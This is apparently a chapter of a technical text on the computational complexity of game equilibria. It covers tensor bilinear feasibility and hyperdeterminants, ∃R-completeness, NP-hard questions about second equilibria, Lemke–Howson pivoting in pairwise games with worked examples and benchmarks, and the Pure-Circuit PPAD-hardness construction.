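To translate the colouring equations, we put all 2n + 1 unknowns into the vector v and a copy of them into w. Each product of two unknowns becomes a product of an entry of v and an entry of w, so x_i² becomes x_i times its copy. The new equations mean the same as the old ones only if v and w are proportional. The equations v_l w_m − v_m w_l = 0, one for each pair of positions l and m, ensure this. There are n(2n + 1) of them, so with the 4n colouring equations the total is n(2n + 5). Each equation fills one layer of the tensor, and together they form the first line of the list above.

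The other two lines also contain u, and once v and w are fixed, they form a system of 4n + 2 homogeneous linear equations for u, with n(2n + 5) unknowns. Such a system always has a nonzero solution because it has more unknowns than equations, so a suitable u exists whenever v and w encode a colouring. Tensor bilinear feasibility is therefore NP-hard.

For the four-vertex graph, v and w have 9 entries each. Proportionality gives 36 equations and the colouring gives 16, so u has 52 entries, which must satisfy 18 linear equations. Replacing complex numbers with real ones doubles each dimension of the tensor, from 52 × 9 × 9 to 104 × 18 × 18.

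### A three-player game without constraints

The three lines of equations have a simple meaning in terms of the trilinear form

T(u, v, w) = Σ_ijk a_ijk u_i v_j w_k.

The bilinear equations set the partial derivatives of T with respect to u, v and w to zero. Suppose that three players choose the vectors u, v and w, with any real entries allowed, and that each player receives the payoff T. The equations are then the first-order conditions of this common-payoff game, and they are also sufficient for an equilibrium. T is linear in each player's own vector, so a player whose gradient is zero cannot change the payoff by moving alone, while a player whose gradient is not zero can increase it without limit.

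The game always has an equilibrium in which everybody chooses the zero vector. What is NP-hard is deciding whether it has one in which nobody does. (A single small gradient step in such a game is a different task.)

Let three players choose vectors u, v and w, each with two entries. If the payoff is T = u_1v_1w_1 + u_2v_2w_2, the first-order conditions require that at most one of u_1, v_1 and w_1 is nonzero, and at most one of u_2, v_2 and w_2. At most two entries are therefore nonzero, so at least one of the three vectors must be zero. The payoff T = u_1v_1w_2 + u_1v_2w_1 + u_2v_1w_1 does allow a solution with all three vectors nonzero, because all derivatives vanish when every player chooses (0, 1).

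With two players, the payoff is uᵀAv and the conditions are Av = 0 and uᵀA = 0. Gaussian elimination finds all solutions of both. Three players cause no trouble either if the payoff is a sum over pairs, T = uᵀAv + vᵀBw + uᵀCw. The conditions are then

Av + Cw = 0,  Aᵀu + Bw = 0,  Cᵀu + Bᵀv = 0,

which is a single linear system. Its solutions can be added together. If one solution has a nonzero u, another a nonzero v and a third a nonzero w, some combination of them has all three nonzero. Gaussian elimination therefore answers in polynomial time a question that is NP-hard for payoffs with three-way terms.

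### Rough approximations are hard too

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only scales. By analogy, Hillar and Lim call a nonzero vector x an eigenvector of an n × n × n tensor, with eigenvalue λ, if Σ_ij a_ijk x_i x_j = λx_k for every k. When λ = 0, this is a system of n quadratic equations in n unknowns, which is why the four-vertex example needed as many equations as unknowns. Deciding whether 0 is an eigenvalue of a tensor is therefore NP-hard.

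Approximating an eigenvector is also NP-hard, even if the ratios between its entries may be off by as much as 3/4. The real part of the colour 1 differs from those of α and α² by 3/2, and the imaginary parts of α and α² differ by √3, about 1.73. The colours are therefore far enough apart that, if every coordinate is within 3/4 of its true value, rounding to the nearest colour recovers a proper colouring. An algorithm that always produced such approximations in polynomial time could colour every 3-colourable graph, and a quick check of its output would identify the graphs that have no proper 3-colouring.

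This result concerns the distance to a true solution and does not show that it is hard to nearly satisfy the equations. A vector that nearly satisfies them may still be far from any solution, just as a strategy profile with tiny regret may be far from any equilibrium.

Hillar and Lim also studied the best outcome of the common-payoff game when each player must choose a vector of length 1. With two players, the best payoff is the largest singular value of the matrix, which standard software computes. With three players, deciding whether the best payoff equals a given nonzero number is NP-hard. To prove this for the number 1, Hillar and Lim build a tensor from a graph and a whole number l. The best payoff is 1 if l is the size of the graph's largest clique (a set of vertices all joined to each other), above 1 if l is smaller, and below 1 if l is larger. They also prove that approximating the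 best payoff to within a relative error of about 1/(2N²), where N is the size of the input, is NP-hard, but this does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within one per cent.

### The hyperdeterminant

For a square matrix, the two-player conditions have a nonzero solution exactly when the determinant is zero. In 1845 Cayley published a counterpart for 2 × 2 × 2 tensors, the hyperdeterminant. It is a polynomial in the eight entries that is zero exactly when the three lines of equations have a solution in nonzero complex vectors. It equals 1 for u_1v_1w_1 + u_2v_2w_2 and 0 for u_1v_1w_2 + u_1v_2w_1 + u_2v_1w_1, in agreement with the answers above. Gelfand, Kapranov and Zelevinsky later showed that an l × m × n tensor has a hyperdeterminant exactly when none of the three sizes exceeds the sum of the other two minus 1.

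Hillar and Lim conjectured that deciding whether the hyperdeterminant of a tensor is zero is NP-hard. Their construction does not prove this, because its tensors are too long in one direction to have a hyperdeterminant. The tensor for the four-vertex graph is 52 × 9 × 9, far above the limit of 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 for the first dimension. Most of the excess comes from the 36 equations that keep v and w proportional.

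Narayanan (2025), in *Hyperdeterminants are hard in four dimensions*, proved the conjecture for tensors with four or more indices, though the reduction is randomised. The proof makes Hillar and Lim's tensor one layer of a four-dimensional tensor and fills the other layers with random whole numbers. For the four-vertex graph, the result is a 52 × 9 × 9 × 36 tensor, where 36 is the smallest length for which the hyperdeterminant is defined. If the graph has a proper 3-colouring, the hyperdeterminant is zero whatever the random entries are. Otherwise it is a nonzero polynomial in these entries, and random values make it nonzero with probability at least one half. Narayanan left the three-dimensional case open.

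Majumdar (2026), in *∃R-Completeness of Tensor Degeneracy and a Derandomization Barrier for Hyperdeterminants*, strengthened Hillar and Lim's theorem for real numbers by proving that tensor bilinear feasibility is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃R). This is the class of yes-or-no questions that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Majumdar doubles the unknowns as Hillar and Lim do, but starts from an arbitrary system of homogeneous quadratic equations, whose feasibility is already ∃R-complete, rather than from a colouring. The proof also adds a layer of zeros to the tensor, so that a third vector with all its weight on this layer automatically satisfies the remaining equations.

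Majumdar describes the hyperdeterminant as defined only when one of the array's three sizes equals the sum of the other two minus 1. This condition is narrower than Gelfand, Kapranov and Zelevinsky's and would exclude Cayley's 2 × 2 × 2 case, but the completeness proof does not depend on the restriction. When the paper appeared in April 2026, it was still unknown whether testing a three-dimensional hyperdeterminant for zero is hard.

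*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) collects the problems known to be complete for ∃R. One is deciding how many guards are needed to watch over an art gallery with a given floor plan. ∃R contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Nobody has proved that it is larger than NP, but most researchers expect that it is, because a solution in real numbers may have no short description that a computer could check.

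### What a guaranteed equilibrium rules out

All these theorems concern equations that may have no solution, whereas a finite game always has an equilibrium.

If a graph has no proper colouring, its colouring equations cannot all hold. A game in which these equations were the conditions for the players to be indifferent among all their actions would still have an equilibrium, but some players would leave some actions unused. Nash's condition requires only that an unused action's payoff be no higher than that of the actions in use, whereas Hillar and Lim's system requires equality.

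Finding an equilibrium could in principle be NP-hard even though one always exists. *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity* (Megiddo and Papadimitriou, 1991) studies search problems that always have a solution. *The Complexity of the Parity Argument* (Papadimitriou, 1994) notes that if one of these problems were as hard as every search problem in NP, then NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly.

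Suppose one polynomial-time procedure turned every graph into a game, and another turned any equilibrium of that game into either a proper 3-colouring or a correct report that the graph has none. If the graph had no such colouring, an equilibrium would be a short proof that it has none, because anyone could rebuild the game, check the equilibrium and run the second procedure. But 3-colouring is NP-complete, so short proofs of its "no" answers would give short proofs of "no" answers for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think such proofs do not exist in general.

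This reasoning applies only to equilibria that a computer can write down and check, which include approximate equilibria and the rational equilibria of two-player and pairwise games. It does not cover the exact, FIXP-complete problem for three or more players, where equilibria can be irrational. In the cases it does cover, a theorem like Hillar and Lim's cannot hold unless NP = coNP.

### Asking for a second equilibrium

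Yes-or-no questions about equilibria become hard again when they ask for more than existence, even in two-player games. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) proved in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium. They reduce from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph with n vertices has a clique of size k.

In their game, each player can name a vertex, guess a vertex or opt out. Let ε = 1/(nk), r = 1 + ε/k and M = nk². The payoffs are as follows.

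- If both players name a vertex, each gets 1 + ε for naming the same one, 1 if an edge joins the two, and 0 otherwise.
- If one player guesses the vertex that the other names, the guesser gets k and the other loses M. A wrong guess gives both of them 0, and so do two guesses.
- A player who opts out gets r. If the other player has not opted out, that player loses M.

Both players opting out is always an equilibrium. In any other equilibrium, each player must expect at least r, since opting out guarantees that much. The expected payoff from guessing a vertex is k times the probability that the opponent names it, so the opponent would guess any vertex that a player named with probability much higher than 1/k. Both players must therefore spread their choices over at least k vertices. But a player who names a vertex gets more than 1 only by matching the opponent, and naming vertex i yields r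 only if the opponent names it with probability at least 1/k. Hence both players name the same k vertices, each with probability 1/k. Every two of these vertices must be joined by an edge, because a missing edge would reduce the payoff below r. So a second equilibrium exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

The four-vertex graph from earlier has no clique of size 4, because the edge 2–4 is missing, so with k = 4 opting out is the only equilibrium. Adding this edge, which removed all six solutions of the colouring equations, creates a second equilibrium in which both players name each vertex with probability 1/4. Each player's expected payoff is then 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 17/16 = 65/64, which equals r.

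Gilboa and Zemel also proved that, for two players, it is NP-complete to decide whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a certain payoff, avoids certain actions or uses certain actions. They proved the same for deciding whether some equilibrium has each player using at least, or at most, a given number of actions. Every two-player game is a pairwise game, so these questions remain hard even without three-way terms.

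Most of the questions on the list become easy for correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution and tells each player only their own action, and no player gains by choosing a different one. The unknowns are the probabilities of whole combinations, which replace the products of individual probabilities, so the conditions are linear for any number of players. Linear programming can therefore answer every question on the list except whether each player can manage with only a few actions. However, correlated equilibrium is a weaker solution concept, because players need not randomise independently. The linear program also has one unknown for each combination of actions, so its size is polynomial in the size of the full payoff table but not in the size of the short description of a pairwise game.

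### From NP to the existential theory of the reals

In two-player and pairwise games, deciding whether a second equilibrium exists is in NP, because a linear program can check a guess of which actions the players use. With three players and general payoffs, the problem is ∃R-complete, a result that Schaefer and colleagues credit to Garg and colleagues.

Nash's theorem does not apply to games with imperfect recall, where a player may reach the same decision several times without remembering the earlier visits. The payoff then contains products of the player's own probabilities, so it is no longer linear in the player's strategy, and an equilibrium may not exist. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that deciding whether one exists is also ∃R-hard, even in two-player zero-sum games where one player remembers everything and the other can reach the same decision up to four times.

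Ordinary finite games can also fail to have an equilibrium if we require a slightly stronger kind. An equilibrium is quasi-strict if every player uses all of their best replies with positive probability. All seven equilibria of the entry game have this property. Every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, and Hansen and Nie (2026), in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is no harder than finding an equilibrium of any kind in such a game. Some games with three or more players have no quasi-strict equilibrium. Hansen and Nie also proved that deciding whether a given game has one is ∃R-complete, even if the payoffs of all players always add up to zero.

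The reduction starts from the simpler problem of deciding whether two players, randomising independently, can hold a third player's best expected payoff down to 0. The third player's expected payoffs contain products of the two opponents' probabilities, and these products alone make the problem ∃R-hard. A pairwise game has no such products, so a linear program can find the opponents' strategies that minimise the third player's largest expected payoff.

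## Howson's pivoting method for pairwise games

The hard part of finding an exact equilibrium of a pairwise game is choosing, for each action, whether its probability or its payoff shortfall is zero. Howson showed in 1972 how to make these choices one at a time, along a path that ends at an equilibrium. This also proves that an equilibrium exists, without using Brouwer's theorem.

### The equations

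It helps to turn payoffs into costs. Take a number K larger than every entry of the payoff matrices, and let C_ij be the matrix whose entries are K minus those of A_ij. With n players, an action with expected payoff u then costs (n − 1)K − u. This is always positive, and a best reply is an action with the lowest cost. If v_i is player i's lowest cost, the shortfall of action s is

r_i(s) = Σ_j (C_ij x_j)(s) − v_i.

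A profile is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every action s of that player,

- x_i(s) ≥ 0 and r_i(s) ≥ 0, and at least one of the two is zero;
- v_i ≥ 0 and Σ_s x_i(s) − 1 ≥ 0, and at least one of the two is zero.

Each player's probabilities add up to exactly 1, although the second line alone would allow a larger sum. If v_i were zero, every action of player i would have a positive shortfall and therefore probability zero, and the sum could not reach 1. So v_i is positive, which forces the sum to equal 1.

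Let z list all the probabilities followed by all the v_i, and let w list their partners in the same order. The conditions become

w = q + Mz,  z ≥ 0,  w ≥ 0,  z_k w_k = 0 for every k,

where M has the blocks C and −Eᵀ in its upper half and E and 0 in its lower half. C combines the matrices C_ij, and E adds up each player's probabilities. The vector q is 0 in the upper rows and −1 in the lower ones. For ten players with five actions each, M has 60 rows.

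The opponents' terms C_ij x_j are only added, so choosing which member of each pair is zero leaves 60 linear equations in 60 unknowns. If these equations have a single solution, Cramer's rule gives each unknown as a ratio of two determinants, which is rational when the payoffs are rational.

### The entry game in pairwise form

In a pairwise version of the entry game, a firm that enters receives 0.75 from each rival that stays out and −0.25 from each rival that enters. Staying out still pays 0. Entering therefore pays 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5 when zero, one or two rivals enter, compared with 1, 1 and −1 in the original game, so each payoff from entering is off by 0.5. No pairwise payoffs can make the largest error smaller. In any pairwise game, the payoffs from entering when neither rival enters and when both do must have the same sum as the two payoffs when only one rival enters. In the original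 game these sums are 0 and 2, and closing that gap by changing four payoffs requires changing at least one of them by 0.5 or more.

If the rivals enter with probabilities y and z, entering pays 1.5 − y − z on average. Each firm can enter, stay out or mix, which makes 27 cases, and each case leaves only linear equations and inequalities. If all three firms mix, the equations are

y + z = 1.5,  x + z = 1.5,  x + y = 1.5,

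and the only solution is 0.75 for each firm, in place of the original 1/√2.

The other six equilibria are exactly those of the original game. If one firm stays out, the other two each earn 0.5 by entering, and the firm that stays out would earn −0.5 by joining them. If one firm enters for certain and the other two mix, each mixing firm is indifferent when 1.5 − 1 − z = 0, so both enter with probability 1/2. The first firm then earns 0.5.

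The approximation therefore changes only one equilibrium. If all firms enter with probability 0.75 in the original game, the expected payoff from entering is 1 − 2 · 9/16 = −1/8. Each firm's regret is then 3/32, or about 0.09, on payoffs that range from −1 to 1.

### Lemke's path

Checking every case is hopeless for larger games. Lemke's algorithm, published in 1965 for linear complementarity problems in general, adds one more unknown z_0 and a vector d of positive numbers:

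w = q + Mz + d z_0.

If z_0 is large enough, z = 0 satisfies all the conditions. The algorithm then has to reduce z_0 to zero without violating them.

Savani (2015), in *Polymatrix Games*, a conference tutorial, works through a case small enough to follow by hand. Two players each have two actions. Both receive 1 if both choose the first action, 2 if their choices differ, and 0 if both choose the second. Let z_1 and z_2 be the probabilities in a symmetric equilibrium, divided by the equilibrium cost. With K = 3 and d = (2, 1), the equations are

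w_1 = −1 + 2z_1 + z_2 + 2z_0,  w_2 = −1 + z_1 + 3z_2 + z_0.

- While z_1 and z_2 are zero, z_0 must be at least 1. At z_0 = 1, w_2 reaches zero and w_1 is 1.
- Because w_2 is now zero, its partner z_2 may grow. Keeping w_2 at zero requires z_0 = 1 − 3z_2, so w_1 = 1 − 5z_2. This reaches zero at z_2 = 0.2, where z_0 = 0.4.
- Next, z_1 may grow. With both w_1 and w_2 at zero, z_2 stays at 0.2 and z_0 = 0.4 − z_1, which reaches zero at z_1 = 0.4.

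The result, z = (0.4, 0.2), is in the ratio 2 to 1, so each player chooses the first action with probability 2/3.

Each pivot increases one variable from zero until another reaches zero, and the next pivot increases that second variable's partner. At every corner of the path, only one pair has both members at zero. The path arrives when one of them reaches zero and leaves by increasing the other, so each corner has two edges. The path cannot return to an earlier corner, because that would require a third edge there. It can leave the first corner along only one edge, because the other is the ray on which z_0 grows forever. There are finitely many corners, so the path must end.

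This argument can fail if two variables reach zero together, because a careless choice between them can make the algorithm cycle. The usual remedy is the lexicographic rule, which breaks such ties by comparing entire rows of the table of coefficients. This has the same effect as changing q by tiny amounts so that no ties occur.

The path could also go to infinity, if some variable can grow without any other reaching zero. *Copositive-plus Lemke Algorithm Solves Polymatrix Games* (Miller and Zucker, 1991) rules this out by rewriting the problem with a copositive-plus matrix. A matrix M is copositive if zᵀMz is never negative for nonnegative z. It is copositive-plus if, in addition, zᵀMz is zero for such z only when (M + Mᵀ)z is zero. For the matrix above, the terms with v cancel, leaving xᵀCx, which cannot be negative because the costs are not. One way to ensure the second condition is to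 add a positive constant to every player's costs, entered in the blocks of C that pair a player with itself. This changes no best reply, and xᵀCx is then zero only when x is. With a copositive-plus matrix, Lemke's path goes to infinity only if no z ≥ 0 makes w ≥ 0. Here any mixed strategies with v = 0 make w ≥ 0, so the path must end at an equilibrium.

The same reasoning shows that the number of equilibria is odd when there are no ties. Every path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. One of them is the starting ray and the rest are equilibria. *The Linear Complementarity Problem* proves this parity for a class of matrices that includes those of two-player games. The pairwise entry game has seven equilibria.

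### Howson's version

Howson's own method does not use z_0 and frees the players one at a time. Every player begins with an arbitrary action. The first player moves to a best reply while the others stay fixed. The method then frees the second player and follows a path on which the first always plays a best reply, until the second does too. It frees the remaining players in the same way. QuantEcon, an open-source economics library, implements this method.

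Suppose all three firms in the pairwise entry game start by entering. The first firm faces two rivals, and two pivots move it out of the market. The second and third firms now face one rival each and are already playing best replies, which the method confirms with one pivot for each firm. After four pivots the method stops at the equilibrium in which the first firm stays out.

QuantEcon's example is matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. Both start with heads. The first pivot confirms that the first player has no reason to switch. The second identifies tails as the second player's best reply, and the third shifts that player towards tails until the first player is indifferent, at probability 1/2. The fourth shifts the first player towards tails until the second player is indifferent, also at 1/2.

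The first attempt to free a player can fail. The path may lead back to a point where the new player is again fixed at the starting action, but the earlier players have reached a different equilibrium among themselves. The method then returns to the previous player and continues that player's path from this equilibrium. Miller and Zucker's formulation avoids this recursion and, their analysis suggests, is more efficient.

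Fargier and colleagues note that programs for two-player and pairwise games existed long before anyone implemented Wilson's similar method for general games. Because pairwise games are much easier to handle, some algorithms for general games solve a sequence of pairwise approximations.

### How many pivots

A pivot updates a table with about as many entries as M, so it takes polynomial time. In the Glasgow doctoral thesis *Games, Fair and Square*, Anand Kumar (2026) does the arithmetic in whole numbers, dividing by the previous pivot element after each step. The division leaves no remainder, because the entries are determinants of parts of the original table, and it keeps the entries from growing exponentially long.

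The number of pivots has no polynomial bound. Savani, in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, constructed two-player games on which the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps from every possible start. *Unit Vector Games* (2015) traces the construction to similar polytopes that Morris used in 1994 to produce exponentially long Lemke paths. It also notes that finding the equilibrium at the end of a given path is PSPACE-complete, which is much harder than finding an arbitrary one. Since pairwise games can simulate circuits, researchers do not expect any other method to be fast on all of them either.

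Such games seem to be rare in practice. Anand Kumar reports that the number of pivots appears to grow in proportion to the number of rows, although nobody has studied this systematically.

### Lemke's algorithm against gradient descent

In *An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, Deligkas, Igwe and colleagues (2016) compared Lemke's algorithm with the descent method from Deligkas and colleagues' earlier paper. The descent method starts from any profile and repeatedly moves in a direction that lowers the largest regret. It guarantees a regret of at most 0.5 + δ on payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1, where the user sets the precision δ.

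They ran Lemke's algorithm on 188,000 games, using 26 months of processor time, and descent on 213,000 games, using 2.7 months. Each run had a ten-minute limit. Some games had random payoffs on complete graphs, cycles, grids or stars. Others were two-player games with private information, such as auctions, which become pairwise games when each possible type of each bidder counts as a separate player. The table gives averages for a few classes, with δ = 0.001 for descent. The times include runs that hit the limit.

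| Games | Lemke: time | Lemke: timed out | Descent: time | Descent: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum pairs, complete graph | 1.3 s | 0% | 0.8 s | 0.0010 |
| 75% coordination pairs, 25% zero-sum, complete graph | 522 s | 74% | 0.7 s | 0.0011 |
| Coordination pairs, complete graph | 116 s | 0% | 0.6 s | 0.0005 |
| Coordination pairs, cycle | 600 s | 100% | 2.7 s | 0.0007 |
| First-price auction of three items, additive values | 35 s | 0% | 1.3 s | 0.0003 |
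| Weighted cooperation, cycle | 103 s | 0% | 578 s | 0.031 |

The games on complete graphs in the table have ten players with 17 actions each, which gives 26,010 payoffs. Mixing coordination and zero-sum pairs made these games much harder for Lemke's algorithm but hardly affected descent. On the harder auctions, Lemke's algorithm began to perform poorly at about 5 million payoffs, while descent took under a minute on games with 30 million. Small changes in the rules also affected running time. In one set of first-price auctions, Lemke's algorithm took 63 seconds on average when ties always went to the same bidder, but 408 seconds when ties were broken at random, with 43% of the games timing out.

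Much of the descent method's speed comes from a search over 201 step sizes at each iteration. Without this search, its average time on one set of first-price auctions rose from 5 to 508 seconds. Lemke's algorithm was handicapped by exact arithmetic, which Deligkas and colleagues had to use because their versions with rounded numbers began to fail at about 60 rows. It was also handicapped by its formulation, which treats every pair of players as neighbours and fills the missing games with zeros. On the cycles with coordination pairs, this turned 25,920 payoffs into a matrix with 136,900 entries.

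Lemke's algorithm did better than descent on some weighted cooperation games, in which players choose colours and earn a weight for each neighbour with the same colour. On the cycles in the last row of the table, descent timed out on 73% of the games, while Lemke's algorithm solved all of them exactly. The worst regret descent left in any game was 0.1065, also in this class. That is far below the guarantee of 0.5, but the games tested were mostly random, so they do not show how bad the worst case is.

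### Starting from a guess about the other players

A game may have many equilibria, but Lemke's algorithm returns only one, which depends on the vector d. Anand Kumar, in a chapter written with Bernhard von Stengel, interprets d using Harsanyi and Selten's linear tracing procedure from 1988. The procedure starts from a prior, which is a guess about everyone's strategies. Each player best-replies to a mixture of the prior and the strategies that the others actually play, and the weight of the prior goes from 1 to 0. Van den Elzen's *Constructive Application of the Linear Tracing Procedure to Polymatrix Games* had already adapted a pivoting method to follow this procedure. Anand Kumar shows that Lemke's algorithm itself follows it if d contains the expected cost of each action against the prior and 1 in the remaining rows, with z_0 as the weight of the prior.

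In the pairwise entry game, suppose the three firms enter with prior probabilities 0, 1/4 and 1/2. Each firm's best reply to this prior is to enter. With weight z_0 on the prior, the first firm expects 2(1 − z_0) + 0.75z_0 rivals to enter. When z_0 has fallen to 0.4, this number reaches 1.5 and the first firm leaves the market. The other two still prefer to enter, so the path ends with only the first firm out, the one with the lowest prior probability of entry.

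Random priors tend to lead to the same few equilibria. Anand Kumar tried 100 of them on a two-player game with six actions per player and 75 equilibria. They led to only seven of the equilibria, and 93 runs ended at one of two pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises.

To find more equilibria, the thesis restarts the algorithm at a known equilibrium with the d of a different prior. This works because the paths for each prior connect the equilibria in pairs, except for the one reached from the start. With the prior above, for example, z_0 rises along the path from the fully mixed equilibrium of the pairwise entry game to 0.25, where the first firm enters for certain, and then falls until the path reaches (1, 1/2, 1/2). In the game with 75 equilibria, restarting from three known ones eventually found all the others. The search is not guaranteed to find every equilibrium, and in this case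 the total was known in advance. It also found additional equilibria in seven of 16 small pairwise games from the 2016 study's generators.

### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

Lemke's algorithm always finds an equilibrium, but the equilibrium may be mixed. Checking every combination of actions for a pure equilibrium takes too long when there are many players. Simon and Apt proved in 2015 that deciding whether a pairwise game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

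Anand Kumar gives a more direct proof from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies each of m clauses, such as "not x_1, or x_3, or x_5". The game has a player for each variable, a player for each clause, and an outsider. Each variable player chooses true or false. Each clause player either points to a term of the clause, earning 1 if the variable players' choices make that term true, or chooses heads or tails. The outsider chooses heads, tails or neither. If the outsider chooses heads or tails, the outsider earns 1 for each clause player who made the same choice, and each clause player who chose the opposite side earns 1. If the outsider chooses neither, each clause player who chose heads or tails earns 1/4, and the outsider earns 1/(3m) for each clause player who points to a term.

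If an assignment satisfies all clauses, there is a pure equilibrium in which every clause player points to a true term and the outsider chooses neither heads nor tails. If no assignment does, some clause player always lacks a true term to point to and prefers heads or tails. The outsider then wants to match that player, who wants to avoid a match, so no pure choices satisfy both. In every pure profile of such a game, someone can gain at least 1/4, so the question remains NP-complete even if each player may have a regret of up to 1/5. However, these payoffs are not rescaled, and the outsider can earn as much as m. If every player's total payoff is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the same argument works only for regrets of order 1/m.

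## Pairwise games that simulate circuits

Researchers expect no method to be fast on all pairwise games, because such games can simulate circuits. Two-action players act as the gates, and an equilibrium of their game gives every wire a value so that all the gates are satisfied. Finding such values is PPAD-complete for circuits with cycles. The construction needs some two-player games that are not zero-sum, because linear programming solves networks in which every two-player game is zero-sum.

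### Gates made of players

Every player chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing 1 represents the value on a wire. The values 0 and 1 are pure bits, and anything in between is ambiguous. Signals must travel only from a gate's input to its output. Pairwise games allow this because the two payoff matrices of a pair are independent. The output player earns payoffs in the game with the input player, but the input player earns nothing in it and so has no reason to react.

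In the following table, p and q are the probabilities that the input players choose 1. Unlisted payoffs are zero, so each player's total lies between 0 and 1.

| Gate | Payoffs of the output player | Chooses 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 1 for choosing a different action from the input | p < 1/2 |
| OR | For each input, 1/2 if both choose 1 and 1/6 if both choose 0 | p + q > 1/2 |
| PURIFY, first output | 1 if both choose 1, 1/3 if both choose 0 | p > 1/4 |
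| PURIFY, second output | 1/3 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0 | p > 3/4 |

The player chooses 0 if the inequality is reversed and may mix if the two sides are equal. For example, the first output player of a PURIFY gate expects a payoff of p from choosing 1 and (1 − p)/3 from choosing 0, which are equal at p = 1/4.

If one input to the OR gate is 1, the output is 1 even when the other input is ambiguous, because the sum exceeds 1/2. The PURIFY gate copies a pure bit to both of its outputs. If the input is ambiguous, at least one output is a pure bit, because p cannot equal both 1/4 and 3/4.

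*Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) turns these rules into a computational problem of the same name. An instance is a list of gates in which every node is the output of exactly one gate, and cycles are allowed. The task is to give every node the value 0, 1 or ⊥ (for "ambiguous") so that every gate is satisfied. A NOT gate must reverse a pure bit, an OR gate must return 1 if either input is 1 and 0 if both are 0, and a PURIFY gate must behave as described above. In all other cases the output may be anything.

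Both unusual features of these gates are necessary for the problem to be hard. Without PURIFY, giving every node the value ⊥ would satisfy the circuit. Deligkas and colleagues also show that the problem would be solvable in polynomial time if an OR gate could return anything whenever one of its inputs was ambiguous.

### Four players in a cycle

A small circuit shows how ambiguous values arise. A PURIFY gate takes input u and outputs v and w, an OR gate combines v and w into x, and a NOT gate turns x back into u. No assignment of pure bits is consistent. If u were 0, then v, w and x would be 0, so the NOT gate would make u 1. If u were 1, then v, w and x would be 1, so the NOT gate would make u 0.

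The corresponding game has four players and one equilibrium. Player u must mix, so x must choose 1 with probability 1/2. That requires x to be indifferent, so the probabilities that v and w choose 1 must add up to 1/2. If w ever chose 1, u would choose 1 with probability at least 3/4, and v would then always choose 1, pushing the sum above 1/2. So w always chooses 0, v chooses 1 with probability 1/2, and u chooses 1 with probability 1/4, the threshold at which v is indifferent. This equilibrium corresponds to the Pure-Circuit assignment in which w is 0 and the other three nodes are ⊥.

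The same translation works for every circuit. We replace each gate by players with the payoffs in the table, find an equilibrium, and write ⊥ for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, which gives a solution to the circuit. The game always has an equilibrium, so the circuit always has a solution. Finding an equilibrium of a pairwise game is in PPAD, so Pure-Circuit is also in PPAD.

### Why Pure-Circuit is hard

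Deligkas and colleagues show that Pure-Circuit is as hard as any problem in PPAD by reducing a discrete fixed-point problem called StrongSperner to it. The points in StrongSperner have N coordinates, each a whole number from 1 to M, and a Boolean circuit assigns N signs to each point. Sign i is + if coordinate i is 1, and − if coordinate i is M. We can read sign i as a direction, with + meaning that coordinate i should increase. The task is to find N points that differ by at most 1 in every coordinate, such that each sign i is + at one or more of them and − at one or more others. This is easy with one coordinate, where it only requires finding a change of sign. But there are M^N points, and the problem is PPAD-hard when there are many coordinates, even if M is small.

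The reduction builds a Pure-Circuit instance that feeds a point's signs back into its coordinates:

- M nodes represent each coordinate in unary, so that the number of ones is the coordinate's value.
- A tree of PURIFY gates makes K = 3NM² copies of each node. At most one copy at the end of each tree is ambiguous, so at most NM of the K copies of the point contain an ambiguous node.
- Each copy goes through its own version of the sign circuit, with 1 for + and 0 for −.
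- For each coordinate, a network of AND and OR gates sorts the K results. AND gives the smaller of two bits and OR the larger. Because the gates tolerate an ambiguous input, all zeros end up at the start and all ones at the end, with at most NM ambiguous values between them.
- M results, spaced 2NM places apart in the sorted list, become the M nodes of the coordinate.

For example, with N = 1 and M = 4 there are 48 copies. At least 44 of them are unambiguous, and the circuit feeds back the results in places 8, 16, 24 and 32.

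The spacing is wider than the ambiguous block, so at most one of the M nodes of a coordinate is ambiguous. The unambiguous copies therefore differ by at most 1 in each coordinate. If they all had the sign + in coordinate i, all the results fed back would be 1 and the coordinate would equal M, where the sign is −, a contradiction. By the same argument, they cannot all have the sign −, so the unambiguous copies solve StrongSperner.

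Pure-Circuit remains PPAD-complete when every node is the input of only one gate and has at most three connections in total, and the graph is bipartite, meaning its nodes split into two groups with connections only between the groups. The corresponding pairwise games have the same structure.

### From tiny regrets to constant ones

The first hardness proofs for equilibria used arithmetic gates and required great precision. According to *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a profile with exponentially small regret is PPAD-complete in graphical games and in three-player games. Chen, Deng and Teng extended the result to polynomially small regret, for two-player games and for pairwise games with two actions and a bipartite graph. They introduced the generalized circuit, which can contain cycles and whose nodes take values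 between 0 and 1. Its nine kinds of gates perform operations such as adding, subtracting, scaling and comparing, each up to a small error.

The hardness proof for two-player games starts from bipartite pairwise games. Each of the two players controls one side of the graph, picks one small player on that side and chooses an action for it. Extra payoffs modelled on matching pennies ensure that each of the two picks all of their small players about equally often. With many small players, each accounts for only a small share of the total payoff, so a mistake by one of them causes only a tiny regret in the two-player game. The construction therefore does not show that achieving constant regret is hard in two-player games. It probably is not PPAD-hard, because an algorithm achieves any constant regret in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial.

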